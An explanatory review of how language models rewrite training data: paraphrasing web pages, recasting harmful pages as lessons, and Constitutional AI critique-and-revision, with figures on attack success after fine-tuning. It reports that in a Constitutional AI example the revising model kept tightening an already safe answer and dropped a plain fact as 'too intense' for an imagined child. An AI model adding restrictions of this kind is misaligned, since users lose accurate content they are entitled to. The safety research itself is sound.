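# Using language models to rewrite training data without changing what it says

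## What does it mean to repair training data without changing what it says?

Rewriting training data means having one language model reword, clean up or correct text before another model learns from it. The original text is the source, the model that rewords it is the rewriter, and the new version is the rewrite. Developers rewrite scraped web pages, encyclopedia articles and the sample answers that teach a chatbot how to respond. They want the rewrite to be better training material than the source, and usually to say the same thing apart from whatever they set out to fix.

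Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The corpus for A.X K2, a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, contains about 8.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, science, books and machine-written text, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less text, much of it requests followed by good answers. It turns a model that can continue any document into one that responds to a user and keeps to certain principles. The boundary between the stages is blurry, as SK Telecom's engineers mixed request-and-answer data into the later part of pretraining.

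Fine-tuning on sample answers and pretraining both teach a model to predict the exact wording of a text. At each position, training raises the probability the model gives to the next token. If a rewriter changes "may" to "will", training therefore raises the probability of "will" instead of "may". One such change among trillions of tokens will hardly matter, but it could matter if the rewriter makes the same kind of change across millions of pages.

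Rewriting is a recent method of preparing pretraining data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) traces the progression from curated books and Wikipedia to web scrapes that grew to cover most of the crawlable web, then to filters that pick out the better pages, and then to rewriting. The team behind Nemotron-CC, a public corpus, rephrased two trillion tokens. A later version is the main English web text in A.X K2.

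### Why not just delete the bad parts?

Many developers clean their pretraining data and leave the model's principles to later training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate passages, not-safe-for-work pages and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text of Beam, a language model. Beam's developers left the principles it should follow to a later round of safety training.

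But deletion wastes a lot of text. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that quality filters often discard up to 99% of a web scrape, including many pages that contain some information but present it badly. In the paper's experiments, about 82% of the rewrites that reached the training set came from pages the usual filter would have discarded. Good text is also scarce, and repeating it has diminishing returns. *Kimi K2* (2025) compares ten passes over the same encyclopedia text with one pass over ten rewordings of it, a practice called paraphrase augmentation. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, an early version of the Kimi K2 model scored 23.76% after the repetition and 28.94% after the rewordings.

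Not everyone accepts that poor text needs either treatment. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models trained for long enough can tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it, including documents whose words had been shuffled. Training on unfiltered data worked best when there was enough computing power, though low-quality text did hurt models trained with less. If that holds for commercial models, there is less reason to repair low-quality pages. The finding does not address pages that are well written but harmful.

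Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that deleting harmful text also removes chances for a model to learn to turn away from it. Their method leaves an unsafe opening passage in place and rewrites only what follows. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this argument in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often harmful requests succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems. The rate was 38.8% with raw web text. Training on only the safest pages raised it to 43.8%, while adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe pages brought it down to 33.6%. The rewrites also explained why the material was dangerous, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of keeping the facts from the benefit of adding those explanations.

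### Four steps from source to training text

Whatever the motive, the work involves the same steps of choosing a source, rewriting it, using an automatic check called a gate to accept or reject each rewrite, and training on the accepted ones.

Yu and Xiong (2025) define the procedure formally in *RePro*. They start with a pool of web documents and a quality score Q, and add every document x with Q(x) above a threshold to the training set. A rewriter R, given a prompt p, then turns every document in the pool, whatever its score, into a rewrite x′ = R(p, x). They rank the rewrites by Q and add those above a second threshold to the training set. In their smaller experiments, a pool of 72 billion tokens yielded 7.2 billion tokens of selected originals and 7.2 billion of selected rewrites.

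The gate in this scheme is Q(x′), a quality score computed from the rewrite alone, so a fluent rewrite that reverses the source's claim can pass as easily as a faithful one. Nguyen and colleagues also gate their rewrites on quality, keeping the top 10% as scored by a classifier. A fidelity check, F(x, x′), has to compare the rewrite with its source. The Kimi K2 team describe such a check, which they apply to each reworded passage before training. Yu and Xiong include fidelity in the rewards that train their rewriter, but their gate measures only quality.

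### Repair, drift and regression

A repair is a change the developer intended to make to the source, such as removing an error or a harmful instruction. Meaning drift is an unintended change in what the text says. A quality regression is a rewrite that is worse training text than its source, even if it misstates nothing. It may be vaguer, shorter, or more like the other rewrites.

Repair differs from drift in being intended, so the same edit can be either, depending on the instructions. Nguyen and colleagues treat the web page as a first draft and let the rewriter fill gaps and expand points. Adding a correct explanation that the page lacked is a repair in their scheme, but it would be drift in a scheme that asked only for rewording. An invented fact is drift in both, and they acknowledge that their freer method risks introducing one.

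One rewrite can contain all three kinds of change. Maini and colleagues print an example whose source is a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the page, the photograph shows three Black victims, two hanging and one lying on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. The page ends with website text about signing in to comment. The rewrite turns this into a dialogue in which a child asks a parent about the picture. It removes the website text and adds a moral frame, and both changes are repairs. But the part of the dialogue they print also omits the year, the city and the souvenir trade. The child mentions trees, which appear nowhere in the source, and the killing of Black people becomes "very hurtful things" that "some people" did to "others". Maini and colleagues wanted to preserve the essential facts, but this passage preserves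 only the topic.

### What a rewrite can keep or lose

A local news report might include the sentence "The policy may reduce theft in some towns, but critics say it treats the poor unfairly."

It contains facts, in the plain sense that a policy exists, it has critics, and they object on behalf of the poor. For facts of this kind, Yu and Xiong sort a source's key points by whether the rewrite supports, omits or contradicts them, which usefully distinguishes omissions from errors.

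The sentence also contains commitments, meaning whatever it binds its author to, including how certain, general and precise the claim is. Here "may" limits the certainty and "some towns" limits the scope. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, gives an example from geology, a mineral inclusion holding "roughly 1.5 percent water". If an editor changes "roughly" to "exactly" and the true value is 1.49 percent, the rewrite is false even though the source was accurate. Kaliutau's test is to look for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out, which can be done without knowing which situation is real. A faithful rewrite permits exactly the same situations as the source. Strengthening a claim rules some of them out, and weakening it, as when "will" becomes "may", permits situations the source excluded.

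Opinions and values need more than this test, since two texts can permit the same situations and still lean differently. Moving the critics to the front of the sentence ("Critics say the policy treats the poor unfairly, but it may reduce theft in some towns") keeps every claim but makes the sentence end on the benefit. A change in the opinion, moral judgement, blame, emphasis or fairness that a text expresses is a value-relevant change. Small changes add up if most of them lean in the same direction. If a rewriter softens complaints about policies more often than it softens praise, it gives the whole collection a directional bias that nobody could establish from a single page.

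Variety is also a property of the collection, so a gate that checks rewrites one at a time would miss its loss. Niklaus and colleagues had small models turn web pages into maths problems, and 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from the model Qwen 3 opened with the same word, "Problem:". Outputs from another model, SmolLM2, had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, every Qwen 3 output had a complete problem and solution, compared with 68% for SmolLM2, yet the model trained on SmolLM2's text did better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the uniformity of Qwen 3's outputs, which they call template collapse. The two rewriters differ in other ways, including SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks, so uniformity may not be the whole cause.

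### Faithful to what?

A cleaned web page should have the same content as the original, without the menus and broken sentences. Paraphrase augmentation should also preserve the content, but vary the wording as much as possible. The Kimi K2 team ask their rewriter for different styles and perspectives. Asking for different perspectives is riskier, because a new perspective can change whose view the passage gives, even if every fact stays the same.

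Repairing a harmful answer should change only the harmful part. Suppose a sample answer about a blocked drain recommends a plunger, then a drain snake, then a mixture of cleaning products that gives off toxic gas. The revision should remove the mixture, perhaps add a warning, and keep the plunger and the snake. Constitutional revision, in which a model criticises and revises answers against a written list of principles, aims to make this kind of change.

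Tan and colleagues rewarded their rewriter differently for safe and unsafe passages. When the source passage is safe, the rewriter earns 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else. When it is unsafe, the reward is the average of two verdicts, one on safety and one on quality, from a model judge (a language model that grades or compares texts). The reward for unsafe passages does not include anything for keeping the harmless parts. The team also tracked how many tokens each rewrite shared with its source. The overlap reached about 98% for safe passages. For unsafe passages it averaged around 63% and stayed close to its starting value, but this doesn't show whether the missing 37% was the harmful part.

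Rewrites of the most harmful pages are meant to preserve even less. *Safety Pretraining* and a later study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), both describe turning such pages into a request and a refusal, which should keep little of the page beyond its subject. A gate that checks whether the rewrite means the same as the source suits the cleaned web page, but it would reject every good repair of the drain answer.

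### One sentence, three rewrites

The sentence about the policy contains no error and nothing harmful, so a rewrite should simply say the same thing. A gate makes a false approval when it accepts a rewrite whose meaning has changed, and a false rejection when it refuses a faithful one.

| Version | Wording | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | "In some towns the policy might cut theft, though critics call it unfair to the poor." | correct | false rejection |
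| "May" made certain | "The policy will reduce theft in some towns, but critics say it treats the poor unfairly." | false approval | correct |
| Charge softened | "The policy may reduce theft in some towns, but critics have questions about how it affects the poor." | false approval | correct |

Changing "may" to "will" alters one word and asserts an effect that the source only allows for. It is harder to catch a rewrite that softens an accusation, such as one that changes "critics call the policy unfair to the poor" to "critics have questions about how the policy affects the poor." The accusation is gone, but a check that tests only whether the source supports each statement in the rewrite could pass it, because critics who call a policy unfair arguably do have questions about its effects. A quality score would not detect either change, because both rewrites are fluent and "will" is, if anything,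 crisper than "may."

Judging a gate takes two rates, the share of altered rewrites it accepts and the share of faithful rewrites it rejects. One rate isn't enough, because a gate that rejects everything makes no false approvals and a gate that accepts everything makes no false rejections. Kaliutau measured false approvals by planting known changes, and found that model judges passed more of them when the surrounding prose had changed too. Kaliutau leaves to future work how often the same judges reject a valid full paraphrase.

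The two errors also have different consequences. A false approval puts an altered claim into the training text. A false rejection does little harm when the developer can use the source instead, but the whole page is lost when the source is too poor to use. False rejections can also bias the collection. If a gate rejects faithful paraphrases of hedged or disputed sentences more often than those of flat statements, the accepted collection will contain less doubt and dispute than the sources did, even though every rewrite in it is faithful.

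## How are web pages and documents rewritten for pretraining, and what is gained?

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) introduced WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), from which many current methods descend. The researchers had the language model Mistral-7B paraphrase paragraphs from C4, a public collection of web text, in set styles. The easy style called for words and sentences that a toddler would understand. The hard style called for "terse and abstruse" language fit for a scholar, with rare words in place of simple ones. Other styles imitated Wikipedia or turned the text into questions and answers. The researchers then trained models on a mixture of the paraphrases and real web text.

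The easy and hard prompts describe the style but don't tell the model to keep the facts, figures or qualifications. The prompts in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), which extended the method beyond English, don't either. Later prompts are stricter. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reuses WRAP's styles for books and articles and adds a reminder to keep "the meaning and every content of the article intact". *KItCAT* (2026), which concerns adding new knowledge to a model, borrows a set of prompts that forbid removing, altering or adding any factual information. Those prompts list what must stay the same, including names, dates, numbers, locations and direct quotations, and require the rewrite to be about as long as the original, which discourages summarising.

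A model can't always follow a more strictly worded prompt. The easy prompt in *Continually self-improving AI* asks for both a toddler's vocabulary and complete content. Toddlers have no word for "percent", so a rewrite in their vocabulary could not keep the claim that a mineral holds roughly 1.5 percent water. The list in *KItCAT* covers things an editor could check one by one. It omits words such as "may", "some" and "critics say", although the general instruction to retain the meaning ought to cover them.

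### Rewriting a long document in pieces

*Kimi K2* credits WRAP as the inspiration for its prompts, which vary the style and perspective of each rewrite. It adds two steps, the first of which deals with length. Language models tend to produce less text than a long task needs, so a rewriter given a whole article may return a shorter one with facts missing. The developers therefore split each document into pieces, which are 256 tokens long in their diagram, have the model rewrite them in order with the surrounding text as context, and join the results. The context helps the rewriter work out who "she" refers to in a later piece, for example, but it could also carry a mistake from one piece into the next.

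The second step is to check each rewritten passage for fidelity, which the team call an initial quality control. They do not say which model or measure they use, what score a passage needs, what share of passages fail, or what happens to those that do. So outsiders cannot tell whether the check would catch a change from "may" to "will".

Their test of paraphrase augmentation had a third arm, in which the model read a single rewrite ten times. The model scored 27.39% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.76% for repeating the original text and 28.94% for ten different rewrites. One rewrite therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain, and variety between rewrites cannot explain that part. The rewriter may have stated facts more plainly than the encyclopedia did, or in a form closer to a quiz question, but the team did not investigate.

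The result is indirect evidence that the rewrites kept names and dates mostly intact, since a rewriter that often garbled them would be unlikely to raise scores on short factual questions. SimpleQA does not test whether the rewrites preserved hedges or opinions. The team used the method fairly cautiously, rewriting each large corpus at most twice. They list factual accuracy, invented content and unintended toxicity as open problems in extending it to other kinds of text.

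### Which kinds of rewrite make better training text?

Niklaus and colleagues compared many more kinds of rewrite while building FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. In each experiment, a language model rewrote web pages in one way. The researchers then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of rewrites and original pages, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The pages came from the most educational part of FineWeb, a public web corpus. For the results below, the rewriter was a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

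| What the model trained on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths word problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, another web corpus, without rewriting | 13.77 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
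| Summaries | 13.01 |
| The FineWeb pages without rewriting | 11.82 |

A Wikipedia-style paraphrase stays closest to what its source says. Training on these paraphrases gave higher benchmark scores than training on the FineWeb pages, but lower scores than training on DCLM. The formats that beat DCLM all reorganise the page, and the best of them, the maths word problem, may keep little more than a topic and some numbers. Even continuations, which are entirely new text, scored higher than paraphrases. Benchmark scores therefore don't measure how faithful a rewrite is to its source.

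The structured formats also resemble the tests, and Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better training text from text that happens to match a benchmark's format. With their best rewriter, the table format scored 18.72 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a passage. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, the table format scored 7.66 and DCLM scored 9.25. Mixing in original web text restored some of this ability. Tutorials alone scored 12.32 on average, compared with 14.30 when mixed evenly with web text.

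Larger rewriters did not help much. With the maths prompt, Gemma 3 scored 13.80 at 270 million parameters, 15.31 at one billion and 14.76 at 27 billion. Repeating runs with different random seeds moved the average by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the drop between one billion and 27 billion is weak evidence that the larger rewriter was worse, but there is no reason here to use it. The rewriter's model family mattered more. SmolLM2, whose earlier training included rewriting tasks, averaged 16.55 across the four new formats, while the other five families ranged from 14.49 to 15.54.

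These findings make rewriting much cheaper. Niklaus and colleagues produced FinePhrase with a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 in about 14,700 GPU hours. They estimate that the somewhat smaller dataset from *Recycling the Web*, which used a 70-billion-parameter rewriter, took about 352,000. But they chose the small rewriter based on benchmark scores, and they note that an output in the right format can still contain wrong arithmetic or stray from the topic. A developer who follows their advice may end up with a less faithful rewriter and have no score that would reveal it.

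### Can rewriting rescue a poor page?

The experiments on FinePhrase seem to show that rewriting can turn low-quality pages into useful training data. Tutorials made from the least educational FineWeb pages, mixed with good original pages, scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for the good pages alone. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that the quality of the source matters little when the text mixed in with the rewrites is good.

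Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion for Portuguese. They took 10 billion tokens of web pages with high scores for educational or scientific content and 10 billion with low scores. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B wrote four new versions of every page, in styles modelled on WRAP's. They then continued training English-centred models on each set, with and without the rewrites, and tested them on 44 Portuguese tasks, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For a 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting the high-scoring pages added 3.4 points and rewriting the low-scoring pages added 0.5.

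Much of the disagreement comes from what each team mixed with the rewrites. Almeida and colleagues mixed each set of rewrites with the pages it came from, so the model trained on rewrites of poor pages alongside the poor originals. When Niklaus and colleagues also tried this, rewriting pages as tutorials added 2.48 points for good pages and 0.80 for poor ones, much the same pattern as in Portuguese. Rewriting does not make a poor corpus good, though rewritten poor pages can be a useful addition to a good corpus.

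The Portuguese result has its own weaknesses. The models with rewrites were trained on about 40 billion different tokens, while the others were trained four times on the same 10 billion. Almeida and colleagues reply that if variety explained the gain, good and poor pages should have gained about equally. This is reasonable, but variety might help more when the text is good. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The pattern did not hold at 1.1 billion parameters, where training on poor pages without rewriting gave the same peak score, 15.1, as training on good pages with it.

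General knowledge is one of two task groups that bear more directly on meaning. The larger model scored 48.2 on it after training on the good pages alone and 44.8 when the rewrites were included. Almeida and colleagues suggest that rewriting may have distorted some facts. Kimi K2's rewrites did improve SimpleQA scores, but the Kimi K2 team started from encyclopedia text and checked each passage.

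Rewriting raised scores on ethics tasks from 40.0 to 45.1 with the good pages and from 31.6 to 37.3 with the poor ones. Rewriting the poor pages barely changed the overall average, so the gain on ethics needs an explanation other than generally better text. The rewriter had already learned to behave as an assistant, and it may have added moral views from that training to the pages. The question-and-answer style may equally have made the model trained on them better at answering this kind of test question. Almeida and colleagues did not train on each style separately, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

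### Code and mathematics

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) rewrote Python programs and mathematical web pages into two public datasets, SwallowCode and SwallowMath. They deliberately changed the content as well as the wording.

The SwallowCode team first discarded programs that would not compile, then those that a style checker rated below 7 out of 10. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the remaining programs twice. The first pass improved their style, for instance by giving functions clearer names and adding descriptions of what they do. The second pass added missing parts, replaced slow algorithms with faster ones and expanded trivial snippets into instructive examples. The team kept the passes separate because the model often did worse when it had to do both at once.

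Each stage was tested by continuing the training of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the two filters together added one or two points, the style pass added seven to nine, and the second pass added five or six. The finished dataset beat Stack-Edu, a corpus made by filtering alone, by 17.0 points. Compared with its source, SwallowMath raised scores on two mathematics tests, by 12.4 points on GSM8K and 7.6 points on MATH.

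The style pass, which was meant to leave the programs' behaviour unchanged, lowered the trained model's score on MBPP, another programming test, by about 10 points. MBPP calls functions by particular names, many of them unconventional. After training on tidied code, the model used different names, so its programs failed with "undefined" errors. Fujii and colleagues concluded that the mismatch hid the model's real ability and dropped MBPP from their evaluation. That makes sense for measuring programming skill, but the result also shows that a cosmetic edit repeated across a corpus can unintentionally change a trained model's behaviour.

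SwallowMath's rewriting instructions include restoring context missing from incomplete questions and answers. The rewriter must infer that context from the rest of the page or supply it from what it learned in training, and a wrong guess would look just like a correct one. Rewritten code would be fairly easy to check partially, because when the original runs on its own, a developer can run both versions on the same inputs. Fujii and colleagues relied on the trained model's benchmark scores instead.

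Niklaus and colleagues did the same, as did Almeida and colleagues. Of these four teams, only Kimi K2's developers compare rewrites directly with their sources, and they give no results.

### Turning harmful pages into lessons

Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* combines several methods, including rewrites meant to keep a web page's information but change how it is presented. They scored pages for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5 (text such as violent threats or instructions for illegal acts), then used Llama-3.1-8B to recast pages scoring 1 to 3 as educational material. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has about 100 billion tokens.

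The prompts call for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a talk, a children's video or a conversation between friends, nearly all for middle-school students. The rewriter must keep the core ideas, remove or rephrase anything harmful, traumatic or "propaganda-like", and explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive. Every sentence must also be safe when read alone. Several prompts require a positive ending.

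This process produced the dialogue about the postcard of the Duluth lynchings. In the printed part, the child asks why people did such a thing. The parent calls the issue complex and mentions two causes, racism and "a lack of understanding and respect". The source gives no cause, so both came from the rewriter. Most readers would accept the addition of racism as a repair, but "a lack of understanding" is a mild way to account for a lynching.

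The scoring determines which pages get this treatment, and its categories are broad. A page can receive a score of 2 for a brief, indirect mention of political or religious beliefs, or for mild medical advice without a disclaimer. A passing reference to a church or an election could therefore turn a page into a lesson about a sensitive topic. Maini and colleagues also used the higher of two classifiers' scores to let through as little unsafe text as possible, and they acknowledge that this overrates some harmless pages. Such a page may come out with warnings about a danger it never contained, which is meaning drift even when the rewriter has followed its instructions.

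### Are the resulting models safer?

Models trained on text that included the recast pages were safer on the main measure. After fine-tuning on maths, they complied with 33.6% of harmful requests, a lower rate than for models trained on raw text or on the safest pages alone. Maini and colleagues then added refusals based on the most harmful pages, which lowered the rate to 25.1%. Finally, they had a model turn those refusals into articles about the ethical principles involved, and adding these lowered the rate to 20.0%. They added the materials in one fixed order, so the figures do not show how much the refusals or the articles would achieve alone.

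Immediately after ordinary safety training, all the models, including the one pretrained on raw web text, complied with almost none of the harmful requests. The gap between them appeared only after further fine-tuning on maths, which had nothing to do with safety. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training after pretraining is superficial. The result gives anyone who plans to adapt a model to a new task a practical reason to rewrite harmful pages. It matters less to someone who will use the safety-trained model as it is.

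*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by an overlapping team, tests how early in pretraining the rewrites should appear. The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the recast pages and refusals from the beginning. Another saw only safe pages for the first 20% of training, a third for the first 60%, and a fourth throughout.

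With ordinary text generation, attacks on models fresh from pretraining succeeded least often when the rewrites were introduced 20% or 60% of the way through, and most often when the model had seen only safe pages. The 20% and 60% starts also did best after safety training. After further fine-tuning on maths, the 20% start had the lowest attack success rate. The team suggests that a model may acquire more durable safety if it first learns general knowledge from safe text.

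SafeBeam is a way of generating text that steers away from harmful continuations. Developers first insert a special tag into harmful training text. As the trained model writes, SafeBeam discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that tag. When the team used SafeBeam, the best time to introduce the tags and rewrites changed to the very beginning of training.

These results don't isolate the effect of timing because, as the team acknowledge, a model that starts on the rewrites later also trains on fewer of them. An experiment could separate timing from amount by giving every model the same number of rewritten tokens at different points in training.

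### What do the recast pages lose?

Maini and colleagues looked for lost information while writing their prompts. An early prompt asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, and the results often skipped critical parts of the source. A second version still left out key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud, and telling the model to retain as much knowledge as possible and not eliminate any ideas, worked better. They also showed outputs to GPT-4o and asked it whether anything was missing.

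The team used those checks to improve the prompts on a selection of texts. In the finished rewrites, they measured how often harmful phrases occurred, which fell sharply, but they published no count of the facts that survived. The postcard dialogue, which is missing the city and year, is their printed example of the method working. The rewrites probably often lose direct quotations too. A historian's page might quote a racist poster to analyse it, but the poster's words would not be safe when read alone.

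The general benchmarks offer only indirect evidence on whether rewriting pages saves knowledge that deleting them would lose. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained on raw web text scored 35.2%, the model trained on only the safest pages scored 34.6%, and the one that also had the recast pages scored 33.0%. Filtering therefore lost very little on this test, and the recast pages did not recover it, although Maini and colleagues argue that training on only safe pages risks a significant loss of factual coverage. The averages over nine benchmarks were also close, at 42.8% for raw text, 42.7% for the safest pages and 43.5% with the recast pages. The case for rewriting over deletion therefore rests more on the safety results than on saved knowledge.

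In the timing study, by contrast, models trained on more rewrites generally answered more factual questions correctly. TriviaQA scores were 12.7% when rewrites were introduced at the start of training, 10.0% when they were introduced 20% of the way through, 5.8% at 60%, and 6.0% with safe pages only. These scores are so much lower than the earlier ones that the two tests cannot have been run in the same way, and neither paper explains the difference.

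TriviaQA is a poor test for this purpose because few of its questions are likely to depend on pages that the scoring marked as harmful. A better test would use questions about the contents of those pages, such as where and when the lynchings on the postcard took place. Comparing the answers of a model trained on the originals with those of a model trained on the rewrites would show what knowledge was lost in the rewriting.

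Developers can also add warnings about harmful text without rewording it. *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 conference paper, describes inserting short reflections on safety into the training text at regular intervals, so that the model learns to evaluate the preceding text. The paper argues that making the data safe is not enough, because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into harmful behaviour. In experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, the reflections made attacks substantially less successful.

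The tags that Maini and colleagues inserted for SafeBeam work on a similar principle. Together with the rewrites and refusals, the tags lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning to 8.4%. Tags and reflections keep the source's wording, including its dates, hedges and quotations. But the model also learns to predict the harmful passages, and SafeBeam protects users only if their software runs it.

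## How do models criticise and revise the answers used for training?

In fine-tuning, the text to be rewritten is often an answer that a language model has just produced, and the same model can criticise and revise it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so they wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, and had the model use it to criticise and revise its own answers.

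### From first answer to training text

Bai and colleagues started with a model that earlier training had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, and each request went through the same steps:

1. The model answers the request.
2. The software draws one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer by that principle.
3. The model revises the answer in light of the critique.
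4. The revision becomes the new source, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with a freshly drawn principle.

A model revised the answer to each of 182,831 requests four times. People wrote 42,496 of the requests, and a model generated the rest. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

One example starts with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store without getting caught. The first answer recommends going when the store is busy, choosing small items and avoiding anything with a security tag. The model's critique is that this is practical help with a crime, and that petty theft can hurt poorer communities and store employees. The first revision removes all the advice on stealing, calls it unethical and illegal, and suggests assistance programmes or food banks for anyone who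 can't afford groceries.

In the second round, the critique calls this answer "perfect". The procedure requires a revision anyway, so the model changes a few words and adds that the programmes could help pay for groceries.

The later rounds are more harmful. In the third critique, the model calls for stronger condemnation. In the fourth, it objects that mentioning that theft is illegal may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggests that a child wrote it. The final revision then leaves that fact out. The procedure had no step for rejecting that change and no way to stop after the model found nothing wrong in the second critique.

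### What did repeated revision achieve?

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models, which learn from people's choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, as did scores that combined harmlessness with helpfulness, but scores for helpfulness alone fell. The team warn that such scores become less reliable at high values. They also read samples and judged that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements.

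The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because an average score doesn't distinguish between its possible causes. Revised answers could be less helpful because they decline to explain things like shoplifting, as the developers intended, or because they leave out something useful and harmless.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking the model to revise its answer without one. Revisions that followed a critique scored better for harmlessness with small models, but the critique made little difference with large ones. They kept it because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

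That benefit depends on the critique being accurate. In samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, the team found that critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. Together with the result for direct revision, this suggests that a large model mostly follows the general instruction to remove harm, regardless of what is in the critique. Readers therefore can't rely on the critique to explain why an answer changed.

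Bai and colleagues also wanted to avoid evasive answers. An earlier Anthropic assistant often responded to sensitive questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that", because the people rating its answers had rewarded evasion. The revised answers were rarely evasive. The grocery answer, for example, explains its objection and offers an alternative.

Human raters judged the model trained on the revisions less harmful than a model trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also judged it less helpful than either. A second stage of training, in which a model used the constitution's principles to compare pairs of answers, produced most of the further improvement in harmlessness.

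### Does the method work with a small model?

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, a model about a sixth the size of the original. Zhang first taught it to follow instructions, then had it answer harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset and criticise and revise its answers. This produced about 11,000 revised conversations, and Zhang used 10,000 of them for training. For the second stage, GPT-4o chose one answer from each pair the model wrote.

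The finished model complied with 42% of harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 71% for the version trained only to follow instructions. Its average conversation score fell from 6.05 to 5.46 (9.8%). Most of the drop was in the second turn of the test conversations, where the score fell 19%, compared with 3% in the first. Zhang measured only the finished model, so these figures don't separate the effect of the revisions from that of the second stage.

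Zhang also describes a "model collapse", in which the model would end an answer by thanking the user and offering more help, then keep repeating nearly the same lines. Zhang traced this to the training data, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. A simple filter could have prevented this problem, and Zhang recommends cleaning the revisions before training.

"Model collapse" usually refers to a model degrading over several generations of training on model-written text, but here there was only one generation, and the data had a specific flaw. Zhang attributes the problem to the model's small size, but did not check this by retraining it on cleaned revisions. Larger models can pick up verbal habits too. Bai and colleagues found that too much second-stage training made their models add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful requests.

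### Who chooses the principles?

Bai and colleagues say they chose their 16 principles ad hoc, and suggest that a wider group of people should eventually write them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) derives principles from reasons people have already given for preferring one answer to another.

A rater's reasons matter because the choice alone can be misleading. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers politely ask for clarification. The rater preferred the longer one, explaining that the shorter one sounded dismissive. A model given only the choice might infer that people like detail.

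Bell and colleagues had a language model turn such explanations into general principles. They grouped similar principles, summarised each group and kept the ones that best predicted the raters' choices. These made up half of a ten-item constitution, and the other half came from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. For comparison, the team used an existing method to make a second constitution from the raters' choices without their reasons.

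They then used each constitution to revise answers to 2,000 requests designed to draw out harmful responses. The critic had to return its reasoning and a list of required changes. They told the reviser to improve the answer "using ONLY the specific critique", in an attempt to stop it from changing anything else. But they also told it to refuse unsafe requests and keep the answer short, which allowed it to cut material the critique had not mentioned.

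The researchers trained both models further on a model's comparisons, then read each one's answers to 100 harmful requests. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained with the new constitution and 37% of those from the other. The two models scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge.

The difference probably comes more from what the principles cover than from the use of people's reasons. The second constitution is mostly about style. One of its principles calls for paragraphs and elaboration, so a critic applying it to instructions for a crime could ask only for better paragraphs. The new constitution includes a principle against false or harmful information. It also draws on the general survey, which the second does not, so the experiment can't isolate the value of the reasons. Isolating it would require comparing a constitution written only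 from the raters' explanations with the one based on their choices.

Anthropic published a new constitution, or set of principles, for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses such principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. Anthropic said it wanted the model to understand why it should behave in certain ways, so that it could apply broad principles to new situations.

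In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough. Training worked better when it also taught the model to explain why some actions are better than others. Documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, even though neither resembled the tests. Improving the quality of the sample responses brought consistent gains.

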